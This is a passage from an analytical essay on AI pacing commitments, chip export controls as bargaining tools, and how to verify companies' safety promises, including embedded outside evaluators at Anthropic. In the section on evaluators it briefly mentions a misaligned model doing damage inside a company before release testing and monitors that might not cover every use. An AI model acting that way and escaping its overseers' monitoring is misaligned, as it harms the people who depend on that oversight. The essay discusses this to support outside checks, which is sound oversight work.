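| 12 September | Amodei's second step: common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies | Agreement across the industry, with government help where the law makes it difficult |
| 12 September | Amodei's third step: coordination with authoritarian governments | Those governments' agreement, and ways to verify that they comply |
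| 14 September | Altman: a written safety case before each training run that OpenAI expects to increase capability significantly | Nothing |
| 30 November | Amodei: a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and the six-week training delay | Nothing |
| 30 November | Amodei: a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Legislation |
| 6 December | Amodei: a pause | A global, verifiable pause that includes China |

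The companies took the less burdensome steps alone and made the more burdensome ones conditional. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, doubted that firms with so much money at stake would hold back if they weren't sure their competitors would too. Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence against that. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest competitor was three months behind, Anthropic gave up almost half its lead. It disclosed the delay without making it depend on anyone else's conduct, so competitors had no condition to exploit.

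In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out the three steps, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies need not take them strictly in order. He also distinguished pacing from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The evaluators matter most to the later steps, because a company can't rely on a competitor's promise to slow down unless someone can check it.

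Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right", which endorses the position but doesn't commit his company to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported the *ability* to slow down, according to a comment Google researcher Stephanie Chan added to the July statement. That is a weaker position than Altman's, because someone who wants the ability to slow down may not want to use it yet.

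Pachocki had proposed a different order of events a week earlier. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Companies would slow down first and an agreement would let them end the slowdown, whereas in Amodei's second step, limits on pace follow an agreement. A hold-out has less power under Pachocki's version, because the others aren't waiting for its signature before they slow down. But a company that has already slowed down will be keen to reach an agreement, and a competitor that hasn't can use that to demand better terms.

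#### Waiting for permission to coordinate

Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree on a slowdown without legal risk. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver or legislation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

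That seems too strong. Antitrust law exists to police deals between competitors, such as an agreement on how fast to develop their products, and a company that writes safety cases for its own training runs isn't making such a deal. But Altman's reply does show that the lack of a waiver is no excuse for postponing the steps a company can take alone. A company that wanted to delay could cite the legal question as its reason for a long time.

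#### A waiting period instead of a freeze

The law that Amodei proposed in November would impose a waiting period on each new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. The developer couldn't use the model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

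Having each developer wait after finishing its own model creates better incentives than a single freeze, because nobody has to sign last and no single date fixes everyone's position. The weak point is the word "significantly", since a developer could split one large advance into several small ones and claim that none of them triggers the wait.

Lifland estimates the benefit on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even incremental improvements. A 60-to-90-day wait would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland warns that the estimates are very uncertain, but on these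 numbers a two-week wait after every model does more than a single six-week delay to training.

#### Who gains from the proposed pace

Some critics focused on who was making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

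The example of the freeze shows why this suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that holds everyone in place benefits the leader most. But Amodei ruled out a halt in both essays, and the 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic. The objection applies more strongly to common limits on the rate of progress, because if everyone slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead for longer.

The same difficulty affects Amodei's plan for global coordination. He described several levels of agreement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argued that each country would lose little strategic advantage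 by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

Arms control is a better comparison for the ban than for the speed limit. A country with a capped arsenal can deter an attack even if the other side has somewhat more missiles. But a country that accepts a speed limit while behind in AI may be agreeing to stay behind, so it will want something in return.

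### If China joins

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks careful developers can make AI safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it lost that last belief. That is also a conditional commitment, but it depends on a belief inside the company, which rivals cannot observe or plan around.

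On 6 December he wrote on X that the US industry should not pause alone but should take part in "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Outsiders can observe whether that condition is met. He thought the chances of such a pause were very low, particularly of keeping it in place for long, "but we should try". This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because a pause that binds China would remove the first of his three reasons.

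A US commitment to pause only if China does rewards pausing rather than racing. If China joins, it gets an American pause, and if it races, the US races too, as it would have done anyway. But the commitment doesn't get either government to act. If Beijing takes the same position, each can truthfully say that it is ready to pause and is waiting for the other.

China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded on 8 December by calling for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on "broad consensus". In the remarks that The News International quotes, she neither accepted nor refused a pause. Requiring consensus would give every participant a veto, which lets hold-outs demand more than any other decision rule would.

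Amodei's promise is also weak because he can't keep it. He runs one company, and President Trump has rejected calls to pause because he thinks restrictions would give China an edge. By Myerson's subtraction, Beijing's incentive to join depends on how much it thinks joining would raise the chance of an American pause. If it thinks joining would raise that chance only from 0% to 10%, it has little reason to stop its own developers.

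In the September essay, Amodei also asked for coordination with China while asking Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from it. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The two requests are consistent if export controls give the US the lead it needs to slow down, but a government subject to those controls could easily conclude that the plan's real purpose is to keep its country behind.

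Amodei expects that no grand agreement will be necessary. He considers it more realistic that democracies will slow down while restricting China with security and export measures, and that China will limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too*, 2026). In that scenario neither side can hold out, because neither is waiting for the other to sign an agreement. But it requires Chinese leaders to worry more about AI itself than about falling behind in it.

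#### The case against holding back at all

Other critics think restraint is the danger. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares the fear behind this view. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, because Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid and, if they escaped disaster, could dominate democracies militarily.

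If that is right, a mistake about the size of the lead could be disastrous. A leader that thinks it is 11 months ahead but is only 8 months ahead gives away 3 months more than it intended, and may not find out until the follower reveals its best model. People who oppose any pause based on a lead have a good point here.

This objection is weaker against a slowdown of a few weeks, since a six-week delay leaves most of an eight-month lead intact. Bauschard also doubts that a lead in models leads so directly to military power, because making drones still requires finding minerals, building factories and training engineers. Mowshowitz, no admirer of Anthropic's strategy, agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

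Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. An eight-month US lead is shorter than even Amodei's estimate, so a pause that depends on being ahead will end before the alignment work is done unless the US widens its lead or China also slows down.

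#### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, the US would proceed as slowly as it could without losing to China.

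A unilateral pause breaks the deadlock because one side acts without waiting for the other to agree. It is also the kind of costly signal that political scientists recommend looking for. If China's leaders fear uncontrolled AI and have held back from an agreement mainly because they expected the US to race, an American pause might well persuade them to agree.

But if China would prefer a pause that binds only the US, the plan rewards it for talking without agreeing. Each month of negotiation brings China a month closer to catching up. If the US has an 8-month lead and keeps 6 months of it in reserve, it has two months for talks, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty that both sides must be able to verify. A fixed end date would limit what China could gain by stalling, but the US would also have to be willing to walk out of talks that seemed to be going well.

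## Relief from export controls in return for conduct

Advanced chips are probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer another government in return for restraint. Amodei wants to keep export controls on them in place during any talks with China, but American officials have already used the controls in bargaining, mostly over trade.

### What the controls restrict

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. A January 2025 rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

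The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China, as they had been doing. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are for a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Buyers with headquarters in the US are exempt.

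Relief from export controls on chips could depend on safety measures, such as a country's developers testing their models before release and keeping the weights secure. It could depend on how buyers use the chips, with inspectors confirming where the chips are and who is running what on them. Or it could depend on an unrelated trade concession, such as shipments of minerals. Conditions on use are closest to the purpose of the controls. Trade concessions are the easiest to check, since customs officers can weigh shipments, but a country can create a new concession whenever it likes by restricting its own exports and then offering to stop.

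### Paying a state to stop what it hadn't started

Suppose a state would gain 1 from some conduct, such as letting companies resell chips to forbidden buyers, but would lose 2 by starting it. The state would end up 1 worse off, so it abstains. Then another government promises relief worth 5 to any state that stops. The state can now start and immediately stop, losing 2 and gaining 5, for a net gain of 3. The offer gives it a good reason to start conduct it would otherwise have avoided.

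The table compares this offer with two alternatives, for a world in which one state is already an offender and nine abstain.

| Offer | Abstaining is worth | Starting and then stopping is worth | Cost to the government making the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 for stopping | 0 | 3 | 5, rising to 50 if all nine abstainers start |
| 5 for stopping and 5 for never starting | 5 | 3 | 50 |
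| 5 for stopping, but only for states that had started before a set date | 0 | −2 | 5 |

Paying abstainers 5, the same as offenders, restores restraint because they would gain only 3 by offending. This costs ten times what the government had planned to spend, but no more than the simple offer would cost if every abstainer took advantage of it. The government could also pay abstainers less than offenders. Any payment above 3 is enough, so the total could be just over 32.

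A baseline date requires the government to give up much less, provided that states believe it will stick to the date. If a state starts the conduct late and can't earn relief, it will carry on and lose 1 overall. If the government gives in and makes a second offer, the state gains 3. Starting late is therefore worthwhile if the state thinks the chance of a second offer is above 25%. If the government has already moved one deadline, states may well put the chance higher than that.

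Relief worth less than 2 wouldn't tempt any of the abstainers, but it probably wouldn't persuade the existing offender to stop either. The offender started without any offer of relief, so the conduct is presumably worth more to it than what it gave up to start. If the conduct is worth 4 to it, it won't stop for less than 4. An offer that would persuade a real offender is often large enough to attract imitators.

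It also matters whether a country is already under controls. A country that could buy chips freely, lost access because it let them leak, and later regained it gets back only what a well-behaved country had all along. Malaysia and the other four countries in the November rule are roughly in this position, so if BIS lifted their licence requirement once they had stopped the leaks, it wouldn't be rewarding them for having leaked. China, however, has been under controls for four years. Any relief would improve its position, so it can gain by acquiring something to give up in return.

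### Carbon credits for a waste gas

In a well-documented case from climate policy, paying factories to destroy a greenhouse gas led them to produce more of it. The gas, HFC-23, is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air, and it could sell these credits to polluters in rich countries. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits.

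A plant that produces waste gas equal to 3% of its refrigerant output makes 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with every tonne of refrigerant. Destroying that gas earned 351 credits, or about €3,500 at €10 a credit. An engineer who halved the waste rate by running the process more carefully would therefore have cost the company about €1,750 per tonne of refrigerant. Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that plants could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He put the value of the credits at €4.7 billion and the cost of destroying the gas at less than €100 million.

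The officials who designed the scheme foresaw the danger and limited credits to plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, so nobody could profit by building a new one. They also used each plant's past to cap the output and waste rate on which it could earn credits, and allowed no waste rate above 3%. Lambert Schneider examined the plants' records in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011) and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it, and that their refrigerant output seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that plants in Russia, under a sister scheme, raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra.

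The baseline date kept new plants out, as intended, but existing plants could still choose how much to produce and had a strong incentive to produce up to the cap. In 2011 the scheme's board cut the highest creditable waste rate to 1%, and from 2013 the European Union stopped accepting the credits. The plants destroyed a great deal of gas that they would otherwise have released, but on Wara's figures the buyers could have paid them twice their costs for about 4% of what they spent, which would have given the plants much less reason to produce more.

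It would be a mistake for a government to ease its chip export controls on a country in proportion to the number of smuggling networks the country closes. The country would get more relief by letting ten networks form and then closing them than by preventing all ten.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

A freeze on a weapons programme is closer to what an AI agreement would involve. In October 1994 North Korea promised the US to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stop building two larger reactors. In return, a US-led consortium would supply two reactors less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The consortium estimated that the reactors would cost $4.6 billion. If oil cost about $100 a tonne, nine years of it would add $450 million, so North Korea could expect a total of about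 $5 billion.

Critics called this a reward for proliferation. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, so it already owed the restraint it was now being rewarded for. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, and in the spring of 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The offer came a few months later. South Korea, which had given up its own weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, got no such package and agreed to pay about 70% of the cost of the North's reactors.

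Defenders of the deal compare it with what North Korea would have done otherwise. American officials estimated that the two larger reactors could have produced plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and the plutonium freeze held. The programme was also decades old by 1994, so the offer can't have been the reason for starting it.

The hope of a deal can therefore explain, at most, the escalation of 1993 and 1994. Nobody outside the North Korean government knows whether it was seeking a better deal or simply trying to build bombs, and its actions fit both explanations.

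North Korea also received a much smaller reward than it was promised. The consortium didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. That October the US accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. It never got a working reactor, and the US had spent about $400 million on the project, mostly on oil. A government tempted to copy North Korea would have seen that it was offered $5 billion in 1994 and had received less than a tenth of that by 2003.

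Critics say the uranium programme proves that North Korea took the reward and cheated. Defenders reply that the reactors were years late and Washington was slow to ease sanctions, so North Korea may have been hedging against the United States not keeping its promises. The evidence doesn't show whether North Korea's leaders decided to cheat before or after they began to doubt the deal. The freeze seems worthwhile for the plutonium it prevented, but the way North Korea obtained the deal set a poor example.

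### Chips and rare earths, 2025 to 2026

The US and China have traded relief from chip controls mainly for access to rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and many other products. China supplies most of them. At each step, relief may have followed either restraint or a new restriction that one side had imposed and could offer to remove.

#### The H20 reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could sell in China under the earlier rules. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for it as well, and Nvidia forecast a loss of $15 billion in revenue. That month China restricted exports of several rare earths in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs. The two governments met in London in June. Caixin Global (2025) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry confirming that China would speed up rare-earth exports and the US would lift restrictions in turn. In mid-July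 Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 again.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, in a story carried by The Sun, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets". Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied to Congress in June that there was any "quid pro quo", and cited the H20 restriction as evidence that the administration was getting tougher. But a month later he called the same restriction a "negotiating chip" that the administration had used in the talks.

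Another reason Lutnick gave, according to Fortune (2025), was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Fortune also said that Chinese pressure had probably played a role. So the link to rare earths is well established, but it is unclear how much it influenced the decision.

China got relief from the American restriction on the H20 chip after easing its own restriction on rare earths. Both restrictions were three months old, so each side was trading away a barrier it had recently created. China gained a great deal compared with May 2025, but nothing compared with March, when it could already buy the H20. An official in Beijing who believed that Washington would have restricted the chip anyway could reasonably conclude that withholding rare earths had worked.

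The reversal also changed expectations about chip controls in general, because once a government has bargained away one control, its rivals have a reason to look for something to offer in exchange for the next. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) contrasted the reversal with the Biden administration's aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible".

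#### The autumn truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they own at least half. Ten days later China announced rare-earth controls that reached even some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the Chinese trade scholar Cui, presents the events in this order. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), China's commerce ministry described its measures as a response to both the American rule and the risk of diversion.

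Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures, which were less than five weeks old. According to EY (2025), the US suspended its rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended the October controls and agreed to issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals.

China's new leverage and the American rule that China said it was answering both came before the American relief. China published six detailed announcements within ten days, which suggests that officials had prepared at least some of them beforehand. We can't tell from this whether they would have issued them without the American rule.

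The two sides also left unclear what China had promised, so a reward can hardly depend on whether China kept its promise. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current as well as proposed controls on rare earths. But the restrictions from April 2025 were still severe after the leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026. The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reports that the White House announced a Chinese promise to deal with the shortages, while the Chinese commerce ministry's summary of the summit didn't mention rare earths.

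#### Stronger chips and a shorter truce

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the measure BIS uses, so this was the largest relief so far. It is also the hardest to interpret as a reward for conduct. It followed restraint in the sense that it came five weeks into a truce, but China made no public promise in return. The revenue, Nvidia's lobbying and Lutnick's argument about addiction are all plausible motives. According to *Xi-Trump September Summit* (Gupta, 2026), ByteDance and Tencent were among the Chinese firms that had bought meaningful volumes by September 2026.

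The truce was due to run out in November. When Xi visited Washington on 24 September, the leaders extended it by two months, though Gupta had expected about a year. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on other farm goods, and that US officials said rare-earth deliveries were also short.

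The short extension of the truce was a graded response of the kind Schelling and Myerson recommended, whether or not anyone intended that. Bessent said only that it gave the two sides more time. A one-year renewal regardless of deliveries would have left China little reason to improve them, and ending the truce would have returned both countries to the restrictions of the previous October.

The visit also produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and plans for a dialogue on AI in November. These are the only steps in the record that directly concern AI safety, and neither side seems to have made concessions on chips to get them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists tariff cuts, coal purchases and military communications among the other outcomes, but no new relief from chip controls.

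#### New controls on both sides

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters and ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) explains. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, and that technology already released as open source would be exempt. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately.

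China may have wanted something new to bargain with as the truce ran out. The ministry's stated reasons were national security, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. One analyst quoted by PBS News saw the list as a response to Western countries' rules on key technologies. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) called the list a routine update for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it.

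The draft's content is better evidence than its timing. A factory that needs magnets stops without them, but an American company can keep downloading the Chinese models that are already public. The draft therefore gives China little leverage over the US, which makes the ministry's own explanation more believable. The twelve solar-power technologies on the full list of 40 would give it more leverage, since China supplies much of the world's solar industry.

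The American rule of 19 November raises the same question. BIS said it was closing a loophole, which fits what the rule does. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress over chips reaching China, which would have given officials a domestic reason to act. But BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has been negotiating with China. The truce expires in January, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February to get a licence. If the US relaxes the rule in exchange for rare earths, it will look very much like the H20 deal, though that wouldn't prove that anyone planned it.

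In these two years, the US never publicly tied chip relief to how safely Chinese developers behaved. A mineral shortage would have been more likely than better safeguards to get a Chinese developer more American chips.

### When controls never come off

A government that never lifts its controls avoids rewarding misconduct, but it can't reward good conduct either. Suppose a state would lose 2 by accepting inspections and gain 5 from relief. By Myerson's subtraction, it will accept only if doing so raises its chance of relief by more than 40 percentage points. A state that expects the controls to stay whatever it does will refuse inspections, however tough the controls are.

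States have good reason to doubt that controls will end when they comply. In 1974 the US Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating. Russia opened its borders after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 President Clinton found that it fully met the condition. He could then give it normal terms, but Congress kept the law in force for Russia until 2012, when it repealed it in an act that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. The annual uncertainty over Russia's trade terms was mostly symbolic by then, but Russian officials could see that complying hadn't ended it.

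China has less guidance than Russia had, because the US has never published a list of steps China could take to get the chip controls lifted. An official in Beijing who read that Washington wanted "as large a lead as possible" would have concluded that there was no such list. If the US now offered chips in return for safety inspections, the same official might suspect that it wanted the inspections for intelligence and would find a reason to withhold the chips.

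Relief also loses value the longer the controls last, because a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own. If China's chips improved enough to cut the value of American ones from 5 to 1.5, even guaranteed relief wouldn't justify accepting inspections with a burden of 2. Something like this may have begun in 2025. After the US allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. That may have been a bargaining tactic or a way to help Chinese chipmakers, but either way Beijing was prepared to do without what Washington had offered.

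The US may still have good reason to limit chip sales to China, because export controls can leave a rival with less computing power whether or not it cooperates. AsiaOne reports that they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways round them. A seller also can't take chips back after the buyer breaks a promise, and the buyer keeps any model trained on them. If a government wants a control mainly to limit a rival's computing power, it should say so and leave the control out of any bargain. It can't sensibly keep the control permanently and also expect the target to behave better in the hope of relief.

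### A bargain that depends on the gap

A deal can last only if the leading side still wants to keep its promise after the other has held back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled when this is possible. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries get this help in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

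In the model, two states can pay for AI research in each period. Research sometimes yields a discovery, which brings in a steady income. A state keeps all of that income until the other makes the same discovery, and then they split it. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI. The race then ends, with a lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

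The leader can propose a deal in which the laggard does no research of its own and the leader hands over one of its older discoveries each time it makes a new one. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology at no cost, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, they race and never cooperate again.

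If the leader shares technology in return for the laggard staying out of the race, the gap between them stays constant. The laggard could therefore always go back to racing, which makes the leader keep its word. With regular payments instead, the leader pulls further ahead every year while the laggard stands still. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race, so the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard can take it and race anyway.

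The size of the gap determines whether both sides want the deal. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40% of periods, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. A leader working alone would therefore need 25 periods on average to make a transformative discovery.

| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
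| 1 discovery | Prefers to race, because it could easily overtake | Prefers the deal | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Prefers the deal | Prefers the deal | Deal |
| 3 or more | Prefers the deal | Prefers to race, because it will probably win anyway | Race |

Two discoveries are equivalent to about five periods of research, so the leader has to be ahead by roughly a fifth of the expected length of the race. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because a leader with more to lose will share even with a larger lead. If ordinary AI is very profitable, the range of leads that allow a deal narrows and may vanish, because both sides gain more from doing their own research and keeping the results. If it isn't profitable, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up without being offered anything. AI in 2026 earns a great deal of money, which probably makes a deal of this kind harder to reach.

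Since there is no agreed measure of the American lead, the model is mainly useful for showing the direction of a change's effect. Export controls that widen the lead make China keener on a deal and the US less willing to honour one. The opposite happens when China catches up.

This also brings back the inducement problem. In the worked case, a laggard gets an offer if it is two discoveries behind but not if it is three behind, so a state can get an offer by catching up. The states in Stafford and Trager's model can't exploit this, because once they start racing they never return to the deal. Real governments do return to negotiations, as the US did with North Korea.

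The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear help to every member that forgoes nuclear weapons, including those with no prospect of building one, so a country does not need to pursue weapons first to qualify. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have, though alliances and other pressures also help explain why so few did. Some scholars think the civilian help has itself spread weapons technology.

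Stafford and Trager count lifting export controls as a way of sharing technology. Like other shared technology, the chips could help a country race if the deal broke down. Renting China access to an American data centre would be safer for the US, which could switch the access off. But if the US broke the deal and did so, China would lose the computing power it needed to credibly threaten to resume racing. China would therefore have little reason to trust the deal.

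## Checking the condition and enforcing the promise

Every conditional commitment needs somebody to judge whether its condition holds. A drafter should ask who that is, how often they will be wrong, and what a party loses by breaking its promise.

A developer judging whether its own condition has been met has a reason to understate the danger of its models and, if it has a relaxation clause, to overstate the danger of a competitor's. An outside judge may have neither bias but usually knows less than the companies do. A mistaken judgement can do more harm when the penalty for a breach is heavier.

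### How often a careful rival looks careless

Suppose a pledger checks a rival every month and wrongly judges a careful one to be careless 5% of the time. A careful rival's chance of passing all 12 checks in a year is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54%. In the other 46% of years, a pledger with a relaxation clause would lower its safeguards in response to carelessness that never happened. If the rival has a similar clause, it would then see a real relaxation and could lower its own safeguards. With five careful rivals to check, the chance of at least one false alarm a year rises to 95%.

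A drafter can instead require the check to report a violation two months in a row. If errors are independent from month to month, this cuts the yearly risk of a false alarm to 2.6% for one rival and 12% for five. But it also gives a real violator an extra month before being caught, or longer if the check misses some violations.

| Chance that a monthly check catches a violator | Average months until one bad result | Average months until two in a row |
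|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival is violating its commitment, and the check catches a violator 80% of the time. The two-month rule is better unless an extra month of undetected violation does at least two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. The harm is probably smaller than that early in a race, but it could be that large near the end.

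The two-month rule is slower but may also deter better. Over a year, either rule catches a persistent violator almost every time, but the one-month rule also punishes a careful rival 46% of the time. By Myerson's subtraction, being careful therefore lowers the chance of punishment by only 54 percentage points under the one-month rule, compared with 97 under the two-month rule.

These figures are too optimistic if errors persist. A careful rival might look careless because it bought a lot of chips for an innocent purpose, and it will still have the chips next month. If the pledger is wrong in 5% of months, but each wrong month has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the yearly risk under the two-month rule is about 14%. A second check helps most if it uses different evidence from the first.

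### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can rarely tell what a company's unreleased models can do, so checks based on public information will be poor. In September 2026 Anthropic promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators embedded in the company. Amodei wrote that the evaluators would verify whether it kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He cited the precedent of banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

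Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model may already have done damage inside the company. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model reveals little about those. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But the argument seems right, particularly for a threshold like Anthropic's on automated AI research, because that research happens inside the company.

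Anthropic first reported its progress on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had started to give METR this access, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with others. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

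A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

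Gyges also thinks the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to reconcile with what METR went on to publish, much of which was unwelcome to Anthropic. The point about authority is stronger, because the company can withdraw an evaluator's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. A drafter could partly fix this by specifying that if the company withdraws access, the condition counts as met until access is restored. The company could then no longer avoid a bad finding by ending the evaluation.

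### What METR's reviews could confirm

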